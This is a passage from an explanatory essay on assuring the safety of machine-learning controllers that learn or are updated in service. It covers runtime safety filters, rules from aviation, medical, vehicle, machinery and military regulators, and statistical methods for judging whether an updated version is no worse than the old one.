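Suppose real patients range from 1.5 to 4, and the designers restrict the estimate to that range. The pump is still unsafe. If the estimate has wrongly fallen to 1.5, the pump gives 2.7 units to bring a patient from 9 down to 5, and that dose could kill a patient whose true figure is 4.

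A limit on the dose works better. If no single dose may lower even the most sensitive patient's glucose below 4, the pump can give at most (9 − 4)/4 = 1.25 units, whatever it has learned. That dose lowers the least sensitive patient's glucose only to 7.1, so that patient needs more insulin later. The pump can give it in further small doses, as long as it allows for earlier insulin that has yet to take full effect, which can take hours.

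### Reinforcement learning with safety limits

The need for outside limits is more obvious in reinforcement learning, because the machine learns partly by trying actions that may turn out badly. "Safe" versions assign a numerical penalty to dangerous behaviour, and often require the expected penalty to stay below a threshold.

An expected cost is an average, so it can stay within a safety limit that individual trips break. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery vehicle that must not spend more than 20 time steps in a hazardous zone. A vehicle that avoids the zone on nine trips out of ten and spends 150 steps there on the tenth has an average of 15. It would meet a limit of 20 on the expected cost but break the requirement on every tenth trip.

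Imrie and colleagues argue that such methods do not by themselves provide systematic assurance. They set out a six-stage process for building a safety argument around the learned controller, starting with the hazards of the whole system and ending with tests after installation. An independent team plans the final verification. Imrie and colleagues also recommend judging whole sequences of actions, because a single action may be neither safe nor unsafe until we know what follows from it.

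Zheng and colleagues propose a runtime layer based on the Simplex pattern for machines that contain large learned models. Tests before release would help set the monitor's thresholds, and formal proofs would supply the constraints it enforces. This is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show that the parts work together in a real product.

### The filter depends on what it can see

The braking filter takes the 30 metres of clear road as given. If the sensors have missed a pedestrian standing 20 metres away, that distance is wrong, and the filter will still permit 16.2 m/s even though its calculation is correct. If the car is travelling at that speed when it detects the pedestrian 20 metres ahead, it will brake as designed but hit them at about 39 km/h.

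One answer is to give the filter its own, simpler perception. Perception Simplex, which Bansal and colleagues extend, uses a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm instead of a neural network. Its designers worked out that it is certain to detect any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where x is the distance to the obstacle and k and b depend on the equipment. With invented values of 0.01 for k and 0.1 metres for b, it is certain to detect anything at least 40 centimetres tall at 30 metres. It is certain to detect a person lying on the road, perhaps 30 centimetres high, only within 20 metres. To be sure of stopping for that person, the car has to keep below 12.8 m/s, compared with 16.2 m/s for the taller obstacle.

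This kind of perception can establish that something is there, but not what it is or what it will do next. A filter that checks only for obstacles would not have kept Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, because the road ahead of the cars was clear.

Bansal and colleagues would let the filter use some of the learned system's output, such as the position of the lane, which could keep the car from braking for objects outside its path. Certification standards normally forbid such use, but the researchers derive conditions under which it does not weaken the guarantee. In the simplest case, lane detection and obstacle detection must not depend on each other's results. But the two may share a sensor, and mud on it could make both fail at once, so engineers would have to justify treating their failures as separate.

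Zheng and colleagues want learned perception to output "unknown" when its input falls outside the conditions it was built for, so that the filter can respond cautiously. This helps only to the extent that the machine can detect such input.

### An override can cause an accident

In Perception Simplex the only override is a full stop, which can cause a rear-end crash. A proof that the car never hits anything in front of it does not cover such a crash. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) with another car 25 metres behind it, and the filter brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Both cars can brake at 6 m/s², but the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. The second car hits the first after about 3.5 seconds, at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

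Switching from an adaptive controller back to an ordinary one can be dangerous even without other traffic, and the danger grows as the adaptive controller compensates for more damage, because the aircraft depends on it more. The F-15's engineers did not simulate more severe stabilator faults because the aircraft might have lurched too violently if it suddenly went back to its ordinary controller. They also had pilots fly formation at a wider spacing than usual in case the system disengaged.

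Bansal and colleagues soften the override by first notifying the learned controller of the limit it has broken and requesting another action. The filter takes over only if the second proposal also fails. This can replace some emergency stops with a gentler manoeuvre, such as steering around the obstacle, if there is time to calculate it.

The fallback also has to start automatically. On the X-15, the pilot had to switch off the adaptive controller himself, and his workload was already extremely high when he should have done so.

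### Safety margins make the machine less useful

Engineers can allow for bad perception and poor brakes by assuming the worst. If the car's filter assumes that obstacles may be 10 metres closer than they appear, and that the road is wet enough to limit braking to 4 metres per second squared, the permitted speed falls from 58 to 39 km/h. The lower limit also applies on dry days with working sensors, which is nearly all of the time. Passengers may prefer another car, and the manufacturer will be tempted to relax the assumptions.

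Learning can recover some of this loss if the filter controls how the learned values are used. Suppose the car estimates its grip from each stop and the filter uses the estimate. An estimate that is too low slows the car, while one that is too high can kill someone. The filter can therefore accept a lower estimate immediately, but a higher one only after enough measurements and only up to a fixed ceiling. It should also return to the cautious value when the temperature drops or rain begins, because the car may have learned its estimate on dry roads.

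A margin can also be so wide that adapting is pointless. The drone that loses part of a propeller may need a command that a healthy drone would never use. If the limits exclude that command, the damaged drone falls, but if they allow it, a healthy drone that has learned something wrong can use it too. Engineers can sometimes tell the two cases apart by an independent sign of damage, such as a change in motor speed or vibration. Where they can't, they have to decide before release whether they would rather risk losing a damaged drone or having a healthy one misuse the command.

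## Which kinds of learning and updating do regulators allow?

Engineers can prove limits on the behaviour of some machines that learn in service, such as a drone that adjusts a few coefficients as it flies in wind. Whether a company may sell such a machine depends on the sector. Some rules exclude learning in service, while others allow it if the manufacturer describes the changes in advance. All of them allow version updates, but they require very different amounts of checking.

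| Sector | Learning in service | Version updates | Status of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | Excluded from safety-related systems | Controlled, documented change process | Proposed in November 2025 |
| Aviation, US | No accepted method of approval | Developer assures each version afresh | Case by case |
| Medical devices, US | Possible under an authorised plan | No new submission if the plan covers them | Final guidance since December 2024 |
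| Road vehicles, UN rules | No clear route | New or extended approval if an approved function is affected | In force since 2021 |
| Machinery, EU | Allowed, with outside assessment if it performs a safety function | An unplanned change that adds risk can count as a new machine | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| High-risk AI, EU AI Act | Allowed if planned and documented in advance | New assessment after a substantial, unplanned change | Due to apply to products from August 2027 under the 2024 text |
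| Weapons, US | Allowed, but changes require new tests | New tests, including regression tests | Directive of 2023 |

### Aviation keeps the learning on the ground

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Developers must train the system offline and introduce each new version through a documented change process. Operators monitor the system in service, but if its performance declines, the developer must make the correction.

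EASA also wants to limit how critical learned components can be at first. Its 2024 concept paper, which preceded the proposal, describes these limits in the most detail. For supervised learning, EASA would initially accept no component at design assurance levels A or B, which correspond to catastrophic and hazardous failures. For unsupervised learning, which uses training examples without correct answers, it would accept only level D. One reason is that methods for bounding how such a network will perform on new data are still immature.

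In conventional aircraft design, engineers can sometimes develop two independent parts of a critical function to a lower level than the function as a whole. EASA's concept paper would not allow that reduction inside a learned component, so developers could not get around the limits above by using two level C networks that check each other for a level B function.

The proposal is not yet law. The comment period closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. In the meantime, EASA handles applications by writing conditions for each project, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

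Some pilots want stricter rules. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that people must remain the sole decision-makers, and that systems whose processing nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use. Taken literally, the second requirement would exclude most large neural networks, whether or not they keep learning after deployment.

On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft of its next concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. EASA (2026) says the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules) and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. A developer can train a controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze it, so covering the method does not amount to allowing learning in flight.

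Approvals may come long after the guidance. The head of training at a flight school told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any system that acts on its own before 2035, even if a person can override it.

According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, the draft also suggests that developers could collect data through "shadow operations". It also suggests that an AI system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than normal, except where a failure would be catastrophic. If EASA kept its ceiling at level C, this could open some level B functions to learned components. The argument for allowing the lower level is that certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do and ignored the accidents it might prevent. But serious accidents are so rare in aviation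 that the benefit would be about as hard to measure as the risk.

### A joint standard that is running late

Aviation authorities usually rely on technical standards that industry and regulators write together, which helps Europe and the United States accept each other's approvals. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

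The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, will cover only frozen systems. Committee slides titled *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limit it to "non-adaptive" supervised learning at level C or below. If the safety analysis puts a function at a higher level, the developer cannot use the standard for it. A second issue is to cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

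The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and planned to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A paper on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA worries the standard will arrive too late to support its new rules. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little about evaluating the finished one. The FAA wants evidence about the model itself, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs.

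The FAA's objection matters for learning in service, because what the agency calls "learning AI" never has a finished model to evaluate.

### Medical devices can change according to a plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for a device and future changes to it at the same time, by submitting a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a further submission. The FDA issued final guidance in December 2024 and a new edition, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

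FDA slides list the three parts of a plan:

- The *description of modifications* states what the manufacturer intends to change.
- The *modification protocol* states how it will develop, test and install each change.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

Once authorised, the plan is part of the device's description. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that the manufacturer has to follow it exactly. If a change is missing from the plan or fails the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer needs a new submission.

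A plan can include automatic changes, but the manufacturer has to state whether software or people will make each change, and whether it will be the same on every device or vary by hospital or patient. In principle, this permits a device to learn in service, as long as the manufacturer can say beforehand what may change and how the device will check the result. A proposal to adjust one alarm threshold within a stated range, after a stated test, might meet that condition, but a proposal to "improve with experience" would be too vague.

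An adaptive device does not always need such a plan. The iLet insulin pump adjusts its doses to each wearer, but the FDA approved the rules for these adjustments as part of the product.

Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung disease from scans, has a plan for updates. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the device was locked and its developers prepared a new version under the plan. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the shares of sick and healthy patients it classifies correctly). It also had to be "non-inferior" to the old version in subgroups of patients, meaning worse by no more than a set margin.

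The fixed targets limit the total decline across updates, which the comparison with the previous version does not. Suppose a device detects 90% of cases, and each update may lose up to two percentage points and still count as non-inferior. After five such updates, it could detect only 80%. A fixed minimum of 88% would stop the decline after the first update.

Most machine learning-enabled medical devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had no predetermined change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorised that year, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. These figures do not show how many manufacturers have changed a device under a plan, or how many plans involve automatic changes.

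The FDA can be more permissive than EASA partly because its devices do different work. By June 2026 it had granted 1,614 authorisations for AI-enabled devices, 76% of them through its radiology panel, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. A program that marks a scan for a radiologist can usually be wrong without immediate harm, and the hospital can switch it off, whereas a flight control system has to keep working until the aircraft lands. Medical devices also face more local variation because hospitals differ in their scanners and patients, so freezing the devices has greater drawbacks.

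### UN rules approve a particular version of a car

Most car-producing countries outside North America and China use UN vehicle regulations, under which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer sells it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, extends this system to software. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its update process. It must record which software each approved function uses and work out whether an update affects any of those functions. If so, it may need a new or extended approval before installing the update. A failed installation must leave the car with its previous software or in a safe state.

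UN Regulation 157 applies the same update rules to cars with automated lane keeping on motorways. In January 2026, a UN working party adopted a draft of a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and reports from vehicles in service.

These rules make learning in service hard to approve, though they do not ban it outright. The authority approves identified software, and a network that rewrote its own parameters would soon differ from the version on record. A manufacturer would have a better case if only a few stored values could change within fixed limits. Cars have long adjusted their fuel mixture in this way, and nobody treats each adjustment as a software update.

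The United States has no equivalent federal approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator intervenes if it finds a defect, so Waymo could install its repairs across the fleet without waiting for federal review. Good repairs reach the road sooner this way, but the August 2025 release with the school bus regression also reached the road without that review.

### What is "self-evolving behaviour"?

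The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers products such as factory robots and autonomous tractors. It requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Manufacturers can assess many other machines themselves.

It is disputed whether that phrase includes frozen networks, whose parameters never change after release. An example is a camera that uses such a network to stop a robot arm when a person comes near. On the narrow reading, the network's behaviour does not evolve, so the special requirement does not apply. On the broad reading, its behaviour evolved during training and nobody wrote it down as rules, so an outside body should examine it.

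The drafting history supports the narrow reading. The European Commission's 2021 proposal named software that performs safety functions, "including AI systems", which would clearly have covered the frozen camera. Lawmakers replaced those words with "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the way a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve after sale, which makes little sense for a frozen network.

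The rule's purpose supports the broad reading. The regulation's preamble justifies outside assessment partly on the grounds that such systems are opaque and depend on data, which is also true of a frozen network. Under the narrow reading, a tiny controller that adjusts one number by machine learning could need outside assessment while a frozen network with millions of parameters would not.

Machines that do evolve must also have control systems that stop them from acting beyond their defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. The first requirement limits what the machine does, whatever it learns, much as a safety filter does.

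### The AI Act allows planned learning

The EU AI Act of 2024 provides for some high-risk systems to keep learning after they are sold. A substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it in the documentation at the first assessment, even when the system makes the change by learning. As in the FDA's approach, the assessor examines a set of permitted changes instead of each resulting version.

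The Act also requires developers of such systems to deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later learning. This rule would cover the sepsis alarm that learns from patients its own alerts have saved.

The Act's requirements take effect for aircraft and cars through sector rules, which can be stricter. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act allows for continued learning, but EASA's proposal excludes it from safety-related systems, so an aircraft manufacturer could not rely on the Act alone.

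Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as 2 August 2028.

### Weapons that change need new tests

The AI Act does not cover military systems. In the United States, Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, sets the policy for autonomous weapons. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any change requires testing to show that its critical safety features have not degraded. Testers must run regression tests on the software, with automated tools where feasible.

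The Congressional Research Service, which advises US lawmakers, gives a change caused by machine learning as an example of what would trigger new tests. The directive therefore does not forbid a weapon from learning, but a weapon that changed itself every hour would need testing every hour. If the tests could not run that fast, its operators would have to stop it from changing between rounds of testing.

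### How much of the old record counts?

In every sector, a newly updated system has no service record of its own, even if the old version ran well for years. Treating the new version as an unknown machine discards that evidence, while crediting it with the whole record assumes that the update made nothing worse.

A simple bound lies between the two. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that the old version meets its safety target, and 95% confident that the new version is no worse. If both beliefs are true, the new version meets the target too. Each has at most a 5% chance of being false, and in the worst case these chances do not overlap, so

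P(new version meets the target) ≥ 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90

Before the new version has run at all, the assessor can therefore be at least 90% confident that it meets the target. The confidence may be higher, since a version slightly worse than an excellent predecessor can still meet the target.

The bound weakens with each update. If an assessor starts with 95% confidence in the original version, is 95% confident that each update is no worse than the version before it, and collects no other evidence, the guaranteed confidence falls by five percentage points per update. It is 45% after ten updates and zero after nineteen. To keep it at 95% over ten updates, the assessor would need about 99.5% confidence in the original version and in each of the ten comparisons. If a machine changed itself daily, with 5% doubt per change, the guaranteed confidence would reach zero within three weeks.

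Driving more miles after an update can restore confidence if the target is modest. A version with no serious crashes would need about 14 million miles to match the human benchmark on its own record, which would take three and a half weeks at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo was driving in March 2026. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles, or about 69 weeks without a software change. A company that updates more often than that can never establish the death rate of any single version from that version's mileage alone, so it has to rely on data from older versions or on less severe crashes.

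### A better version can be harder to trust

Using the old version's record as the starting belief about the new one, and then updating that belief as the new version runs, can be too optimistic even if the new version is certainly no worse. Bev Littlewood and colleagues showed this in a 2020 paper on replacing software with a version thought to be better.

An invented example shows why. An assessor is 90% sure that the old program never fails. If it has a fault, it fails once in 100 hours on average. The developers release a new version that is certainly at least as good. If the old program had the fault, the new one still has it, but fails only once in 1,000 hours.

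The new version then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. If the assessor reasons from the old program's failure rate, a faulty program would have had only a 0.005% chance of surviving that long (e^(−10)), so the remaining doubt is 0.0005%. But the new version would have had a 37% chance of surviving even with the fault (e^(−1)). The correct remaining doubt is

0.1 × 0.37 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37) = 3.9%

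That is nearly 8,000 times as much. The improvement made the fault rarer, and a rarer fault is harder to rule out with a failure-free test run. The new version is safer, but an assessor who uses the old program's failure rate will be far too confident that the new version has no faults.

This happens whenever developers repair frequent failures and leave rare ones. Littlewood and colleagues instead combine evidence about the old version with a stated degree of confidence that the new one is better, and draw the least favourable conclusion that fits both.

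### Regression suites

An assessor needs reason to believe that a new version is no worse than the old one. Developers usually start with a regression suite, a stored set of cases that they run on every new version. The suite should include failures they have already fixed and situations the old version handled well, such as a long stop behind a school bus.

A test suite can show that known faults have not returned but, like any scenario catalogue, it cannot bound the failure rate. Some cases also need to stay hidden from the developers, who might otherwise adjust the software until every case passes.

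Retrained networks rarely improve on every case. Suppose a suite holds 5,000 cases, and a retrained network corrects 60 of the old network's errors but makes 50 new ones. Its score rises by 0.2 percentage points, but it is more dangerous if the corrections involve distant signs and the new errors involve children. Developers therefore have to examine the new errors rather than rely on the change in score.

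### Silent parallel running

Silent parallel running is shadow mode applied to an update: the new version receives the same live data as the old one, which stays in control. This adds situations that nobody thought to store. It also shows how much of the old record is relevant, because

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + r

where r is the share of cases in which the new version would fail and the old one would not. Any such case must be one where the two versions act differently, so engineers can ignore the rest.

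Suppose they compare the versions in 10,000 encounters and find 20 differences, none of which would have been dangerous. By the 3/n rule, r is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. If the old version misses 0.1% of pedestrians, the new one misses at most 0.13%. This bound is useful for a detector with a modest target but far too loose for aviation's strictest limits.

How quickly reviewers can check the differences depends on how many decisions the update changes. Changing a threshold may alter a few decisions in a thousand. Retraining can alter many more, as with the two image classifiers that had equal scores but disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs. At that rate, reviewers would have 1,600 differences to judge in 10,000 encounters.

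As in any shadow trial, engineers cannot see what would have followed if the new version had acted.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the new version controls a small part of the fleet before the rest receives it. Engineers can then see the consequences of its actions while most of the public is exposed only to the old version.

A hypothetical fleet drives 4 million miles a week, and an update introduces a fault that causes an incident every 100,000 miles on average. If every car receives the update, there are about 40 incidents a week, the first after about four hours on average. If engineers then need two weeks to repair the fault, another 80 incidents are expected before they finish. If only 1% of the cars receive the update, the first incident takes about two and a half weeks to appear on average, but fewer than one more is expected during the two-week repair. Returning those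 cars to the old version during the repair would remove even that risk.

The main benefit of a small first stage is that fewer people are exposed to a fault while engineers respond. A fault takes the same average mileage to appear whether an update goes to a few cars or the whole fleet, so rare faults take longer to appear in a small stage. In autumn 2026, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes about once every 2 million miles. In four weeks, 1% of the fleet would drive 160,000 miles and have only an 8% chance of showing a fault that rare.

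Developers can learn more from the same mileage by spreading it across the operating domain, which tests more of what the update might have broken. A first stage confined to sunny suburbs provides little evidence about snow or roadworks. Developers can also set the length of each stage by miles driven instead of by days. If 1% of the fleet has to complete 300,000 miles without a given kind of incident before the next stage, the developer has a 95% upper bound of one such incident per 100,000 miles before the update reaches any other vehicles. If the vehicles in that stage cover 40,000 miles a week between them, it lasts seven and a half weeks, which is a long time to withhold an urgent repair from the other 99%.
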